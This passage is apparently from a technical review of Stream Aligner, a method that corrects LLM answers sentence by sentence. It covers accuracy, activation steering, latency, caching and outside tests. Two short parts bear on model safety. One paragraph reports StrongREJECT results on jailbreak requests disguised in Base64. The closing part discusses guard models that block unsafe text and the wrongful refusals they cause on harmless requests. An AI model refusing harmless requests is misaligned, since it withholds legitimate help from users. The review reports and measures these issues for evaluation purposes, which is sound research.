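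The 8B model's gains may instead come from the training data. Stronger models wrote the corrections, and one of them, Llama3-70B-Instruct, scores 22 points higher than Llama3-8B-Instruct in Meta's figures. A corrector that learns from such models can pass on skill that the upstream model never had. Some corrections directly give the result of a calculation, as in the base-12 example. Supervised fine-tuning failed, which is some evidence against this explanation because it suggests that the annotators' skill does not transfer easily. But it may have failed because a few thousand questions are too few to change a chat model that Meta had already trained on more than ten million human-annotated examples.

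Lou and colleagues don't report how well the corrector answers the questions by itself, which would be a simple control. Its score could be high. The 8B corrector started from Llama3-8B, and Meta's model card reports 29.1% for a chat model built from the same base, which is more than the two 8B models scored working together.

The "continue" variant comes close to this control, because the corrector finishes the answer alone. In mathematics, it did better than the standard loop in the early rounds, partly because its answers were complete and the loop's were not yet. It passed the unaided upstream model after one round, when the corrector had written nearly all of the solution. The standard loop needed four and six rounds to do so, presumably for the smaller and the larger pair of models. Completeness does not explain the variant's lead over the upstream model, which also wrote complete answers.

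Lou and colleagues suggest that early corrections matter most because a few key steps decide whether a solution succeeds. That may be true, but the upstream model contributes nothing after the corrector takes over, so the corrector must supply any knowledge needed to finish the solution. With more rounds, the two variants reach similar accuracy, as expected, because the corrector has less left to write alone. Lou and colleagues kept the standard loop as their main method because "continue" requires more computation.

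### A direction for rewriting

Lou and colleagues also looked inside a corrector, repeating an experiment that Ji and colleagues had done with Aligner. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers, its *activations*. They wanted to know whether some pattern in these numbers goes with rewriting rather than copying.

To find one, Lou and colleagues had the corrector write a correction for each of a set of questions with original answers. They then gave it the same input again, followed by the opening tokens of either the original answer or the correction, and recorded its activations. The corrector is partway through copying in the first case and rewriting in the second. Subtracting one set of activations from the other removes much of what the two cases share, such as the topic. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a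 set of points is most spread out, then reduces the differences to a single direction, $V_c$.

The formulas in the appendix seem to have their labels swapped, since the set called "correction" contains the tokens of the original answer. This should not matter much, because principal component analysis does not determine which end of a direction is positive, and the researchers have to find out by experiment which end corresponds to rewriting.

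With the direction in hand, they measured how active it was in each layer:

$$r(l,k)=h_{l,k}^{\top}V_c$$

where $h_{l,k}$ is the list of activations in layer $l$ at token $k$. Ji and colleagues had scanned Aligner this way over the first 20 tokens of two answers, one that it rewrote and one that it mostly copied. The scans differed mainly in the early layers. They concluded that Aligner decides in those layers how much to change and carries out the decision in the later ones. Lou and colleagues scanned 25 tokens and saw a similar pattern, but with more layers involved in the decision to correct.

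They also changed the activations directly by adding $\alpha V_c$ during generation, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and can be negative. They used the Levenshtein ratio to measure how far the output departed from the original. This ratio is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original into the correction, divided by the length of the original. An exact copy scores 0, and five changes to a 20-token sentence score 0.25. The average ratio rose roughly linearly with $\alpha$, from near-copying at the negative end to much heavier rewriting at the positive end. Ji and colleagues had found that a linear fit explained about 93% of the variation for Aligner.

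This is good evidence that the direction influences how much text the corrector rewrites. Disturbing a model's activations at random might make it depart from the original, but would be unlikely to make it copy more faithfully. Lou and colleagues make the stronger claim that the corrector has internalized the "correction paradigm", with an implicit judge of errors and an implicit writer of corrections. The Levenshtein ratio cannot establish that, because introducing a mistake affects it in the same way as fixing one, and they do not report how steering affected accuracy.

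The straight line also does not support the paper's view that correction is a matter of degree rather than a choice between copying and rewriting. The average would rise just as smoothly if the corrector either copied each sentence or rewrote it completely, and $\alpha$ changed only how often it rewrote. Testing whether the early layers make the decision would require steering those layers alone.

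Lou and colleagues attribute the extra decision layers to mathematics, where finding the error usually takes most of the effort. Both correctors were built on Llama2-7B, but Aligner was trained to rewrite whole answers to general questions, while the Stream Aligner corrector was trained to rewrite single sentences of mathematics. The difference in subject, the difference in the amount of text rewritten, or the choice of examples could account for the extra layers. Lou and colleagues had already reproduced Aligner on mathematics for their accuracy comparison, and scanning a mathematics Aligner built on Llama2-7B would have removed the difference in subject.

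## Speed, cost and tests by other research groups

Lou and colleagues report that Aligner's *first-token latency*, the time a user waits before the first piece of the answer appears, is 10 times Stream Aligner's. Aligner's corrector can't begin until the upstream model has written the whole draft, whereas Stream Aligner's begins after one sentence. The user can read the Stream Aligner corrector's words as soon as they are written because the loop never changes them later.

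The ratio can differ from 10. If the upstream model takes about the same time on each sentence, the ratio is roughly the number of sentences in the draft, perhaps 3 for a short reply and 50 for a long one. Lou and colleagues don't report times in seconds, the hardware they used or the length of the answers.

Liu, Liu and colleagues timed Aligner in *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025). An 8B Llama model took 0.022 seconds to produce its first token on its own and 10.14 seconds with a 1B Aligner added. At the model's speed of 17.5 tokens a second, that is long enough to write a draft of about 177 tokens. Stream Aligner would only have to wait for the first sentence, which would take about 1.4 seconds if it had 25 tokens.

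At these speeds, the complete answer would take roughly 17 seconds with either method, compared with 10 for the 8B model alone. In both methods, the upstream model writes about 177 tokens and the corrector writes about as many again. Stream Aligner's text would come in bursts, with about a second of new text followed by a 1.4-second pause while the upstream model writes the next sentence.

### Time per token

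Lou and colleagues also report that Stream Aligner's time per token is 0.80 of Aligner's, with the same upstream model and correctors of equal size. Their explanation is that more of the tokens come from the corrector, which is usually the smaller and faster model. It isn't obvious why that should be so, since in both methods the upstream model writes a draft and the corrector writes the final text. Suppose the upstream model takes $u$ seconds per token and the corrector takes $c$. If the draft has $D$ tokens and the final answer has $C$, then the time per token of the final answer, leaving out the time for reading, is

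$$\frac{Du+Cc}{C}=c+u\,\frac{D}{C}.$$

When the correction is as long as the draft, this comes to $u+c$ for both methods. For the ratio to be 0.80, $D/C$ must be smaller for Stream Aligner than for Aligner. If the corrector is much faster than the upstream model, Stream Aligner's corrections would have to be about 25% longer than Aligner's for drafts of the same length. But longer corrections lower the time per token without giving the user a complete answer any sooner, and Lou and colleagues don't report the time per answer.

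Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with their reason for rejecting the "continue" variant, in which the corrector finishes the answer alone. They say this variant requires more computation, although the smaller model does most of the writing.

When correcting answers from Llama3-8B-Instruct, the 2B corrector needed about half the inference time of the 8B corrector and brought just over half the gain in mathematics.

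### Reading the same text again

Stream Aligner requires both models to process the growing answer again in every round, which Aligner mostly avoids. For example, a question might have 50 tokens and its answer ten sentences of 25 tokens each. If corrections are as long as the sentences they replace, the upstream model processes 50 tokens in round 1 and 275 tokens (the question and nine corrected sentences) in round 10. In each round, the corrector processes the same text plus the new sentence.

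| | Stream Aligner, no caching | Stream Aligner, with caching | Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream model reads | 1,625 | 50 to 275 | 50 |
| Corrector reads | 1,875 | 300 to 525 | 300 |
| Total read | 3,500 | 350 to 800 | 350 |
| Total written by both models | 500 | 500 | 500 |

These figures leave out the corrector's instructions and the final round, in which the corrector returns an empty sentence.

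With caching, a model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it processes. The results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the model can reuse them as long as the beginning of the input stays the same. The saving depends on how often the corrector rewrites. Both models already have the results they need after a copied sentence, but they both have to process the new version of a rewritten one. The corrector can't reuse the results it stored while writing that version because they also depend on the rejected sentence. The table's lower figures are for an answer in which the corrector copies every sentence, and the upper figures are for one in which it rewrites every sentence.

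Caching matters more as answers get longer. With a question of $q$ tokens and $n$ sentences of $s$ tokens, the two models read $2nq+n^2s$ tokens without caching. For 100 sentences, they read 260,000 tokens without caching and at most 7,550 with it, compared with 2,600 for Aligner. A model reads tokens much faster than it writes them, because it can process many input tokens at once but has to write output tokens one at a time. For the ten-sentence answer, writing the 500 tokens would therefore probably take most of the time.

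Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* that a separate corrector can't use the upstream model's cache. They built their correctors as adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the upstream model. These take effect only after a trigger sequence in the text, so the cached results for everything before it remain valid. In five-turn conversations, the time to the first token stayed constant, whereas with ordinary adapters it grew with the length of the conversation. But this design requires access to the upstream model's weights, and the saving disappears if the adapters correct another model's text. Stream Aligner can work with many upstream models but can't share their caches.

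### Continuing an edited answer

Unlike Aligner, Stream Aligner needs an upstream model that can continue a partly written, edited answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, because they control everything the model reads. A commercial interface allows it only if the provider lets customers supply the beginning of the model's reply. Otherwise, customers could paste the partial answer into a new message and ask the model to continue, but the model might start again or comment on the text instead. The provider also decides whether to cache text between rounds, since each round is a separate request.

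Lou and colleagues tested Stream Aligner only with open-weight upstream models, whereas Ji and colleagues also tested Aligner with closed models such as GPT-4. So there is no evidence yet of how Stream Aligner performs through a commercial interface.

Lou and colleagues list three limitations of their own. The corrector adds computation whenever the system answers a question. The method needs fairly high-quality training data, and a small corrector has trouble with very difficult inputs unlike those it learned from. They also tested only two kinds of task, general questions and mathematics, for lack of computing resources. (Their experiments section mentions summaries as well, but they report no results for them.)

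### Outside tests of Aligner

Lou and colleagues have published their code on GitHub, but there is no known outside replication of Stream Aligner. Other groups have tested Aligner, with mixed results.

Liu and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own method, the Residual Alignment Model. This also pairs a large model with a small one, but the two choose each token together. The large model proposes several candidate tokens, the small model gives each a weight, and the system draws one at random according to the weights. In symbols, an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has probability

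$$P(y\mid x)\propto P_M(y\mid x)\,Q_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $P_M$ is the large model and $Q_\theta$ the small one. The small model never has to wait for a draft, and the first token took only 0.31 seconds in the timing test. However, both models must use the same vocabulary of tokens, which rules out most pairings and makes closed models difficult to use.

One test, AlpacaEval 2, uses a judge to compare answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's answers. Another compared summaries of 300 forum posts with reference summaries. The scores below are ordinary win rates, where 50% means parity, and are corrected for judges' preference for longer answers.

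| Upstream model | Test and judge | Alone | With Aligner | With Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, with a 1B second model | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 | 7.72% | 2.49% | 8.33% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, with a 3B second model | Summaries, Qwen2.5-72B | 58.64% | 61.82% | 64.91% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, with a 3B second model | Summaries, GPT-4 | 66.89% | 56.48% | 71.56% |

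In the first row, Liu and colleagues' method gained only 0.61 points, or about five questions, so it may not have improved on the 8B model. Aligner's loss is much larger than that gain. On the summaries, Aligner helped according to one judge and hurt according to the other, with the same upstream model and corrector. Across all of Liu and colleagues' main tests, Aligner lowered 28 of 32 length-controlled scores, while their method raised all 32.

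Liu and colleagues think unfamiliar inputs caused Aligner's poor results on one dataset, Anthropic's collection of preferred and rejected answers. An aligner takes both a question and a draft as input, and either can differ from its training data. The researchers trained their aligner with the rejected answers as drafts and the preferred answers as corrections. When they used it, the drafts came from the upstream model, and many were probably already good.

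One reply is that Liu and colleagues did not train their corrector the way Ji and colleagues trained Aligner. They used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, where the preferred answer is a separate answer to the same question rather than an edit of the rejected one. A corrector trained on such pairs learns to replace drafts and rarely sees one that it should leave alone. Liu and colleagues did warm theirs up on about 10,000 examples, but this does not replace training on real corrections.

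Unfamiliar drafts are an unlikely explanation for the fall from 7.72% to 2.49% either, because the training drafts for that test came from the upstream model itself. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting and the limits of a 1B model, which tends to repeat itself and lose track of long texts. A 1B model fine-tuned to answer alone scored 1.40%, so the corrected answers scored closer to a 1B model's own answers than to the drafts. Ji and colleagues' smallest corrector had 2B parameters.

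Stream Aligner should be less vulnerable to some of these problems. Its corrector learned from actual edits, including many copies, and a small model can write one sentence more easily than a whole answer. But the corrector also reads the prefix, which can be unfamiliar too once it contains the corrector's own mistakes. Lou and colleagues didn't test an upstream model that was new to the corrector, so their results don't show how much unfamiliar inputs matter. Putting the same corrector behind a model from another family would be a more demanding test.

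### Can an ordinary chat model do the correcting?

Azmat, Abbas and colleagues at IBM (2025) got better results in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* with a 7B corrector they call "w2s-aligner". This is Ji and colleagues' Aligner. Azmat and colleagues cite the Aligner paper for it and prompt it to edit a question-answer pair "to make it more helpful and harmless". They had three 7B or 8B base models without safety training answer prompts from six benchmarks. Three judge models then decided by majority vote whether the original or the corrected answer was free of harmful content. The judges chose Aligner's version between 89% and 95% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

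A corrector has a lot to fix in a base model's answers, so these results are weak evidence of how much Aligner would add to a modern chat model. The judges also agreed only weakly, with a score of 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A second panel, made up of reward models, agreed somewhat more (0.43) and gave Aligner between 73% and 95%.

Aligner also made the base models less likely to comply with dangerous requests. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden prompts scored from 0 (safe) to 1 (most harmful), it lowered Mistral-7B's score from 0.390 to 0.026. It lowered the score less, from 0.214 to 0.139, when Azmat and colleagues disguised the requests in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits.

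Azmat and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general chat model that they only prompted to correct the answers, beat Aligner on all six benchmarks with the first panel and on five of six with the second. This result counts most against trained correctors. Campbell and colleagues did not test Aligner, but they trained their own correctors for six kinds of harm and found that Granite chat models with no training in correction did about as well.

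Lou and colleagues don't report testing an untuned Llama3-8B-Instruct as the corrector, with the same short instruction they gave the annotators. If it did as well as the trained corrector, developers could use sentence-by-sentence correction without collecting training data.

Azmat and colleagues also tested whether Aligner rewrites harmful answers and leaves harmless ones alone. Aligner doesn't label answers as harmful or harmless, so they counted an answer as flagged if Aligner changed it substantially. By one of their similarity measures, Aligner flagged 90% of the harmful answers on a benchmark that includes harmless answers to alarming-sounding questions, but 54% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Rewriting a harmless answer may do no damage, but Stream Aligner decides whether to rewrite at every sentence, so it has many more chances to change text that was fine.

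### Detecting harm instead of rewriting it

Checking each sentence for safety and stopping the answer if something is wrong takes less computation than correcting the sentences. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained *SentGuard*, a 4B model, to do this. At the end of each sentence, it reads the user's question and the answer so far and judges whether the text is safe. The user sees a sentence only after it has passed. Averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences, and it wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point.

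Unlike Stream Aligner's corrector, SentGuard can check one sentence while the upstream model writes the next. Yu and colleagues estimated the added delay by replaying answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with 36 milliseconds per check. Pausing for every check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. Checking in parallel adds only the last 36, as long as the upstream model takes longer to write a chunk than SentGuard takes to check it. At 320 tokens a second, the highest speed they tried, the upstream model writes chunks faster than SentGuard can check them, and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

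Stream Aligner can't overlap the work in this way, because the upstream model needs the corrected sentence before it can continue. Its corrector also has to write out every sentence, even one it only copies. A system could reduce both delays by letting the upstream model continue from its own sentence while the corrector works, and discarding the continuation only if the corrector changes that sentence. This would save the most time with a good upstream model, whose sentences rarely need changing.

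Unlike Stream Aligner, SentGuard can stop a harmful answer but can't turn it into a useful one, and it does not look for mistakes in algebra. Both methods judge a sentence without seeing what follows. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that missing context can cause many wrongful refusals when a guard checks every token. Such a guard may block the phrase "how to overdose" in a text about preventing overdoses. On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, the original guard led to wrongful refusals 28.37% of the time. Adding a second check that predicts how the text will continue before blocking it reduced the rate to 7.20%. A whole sentence gives more context than a token, but Stream Aligner's corrector can still rewrite an alarming sentence that the next one would have explained.
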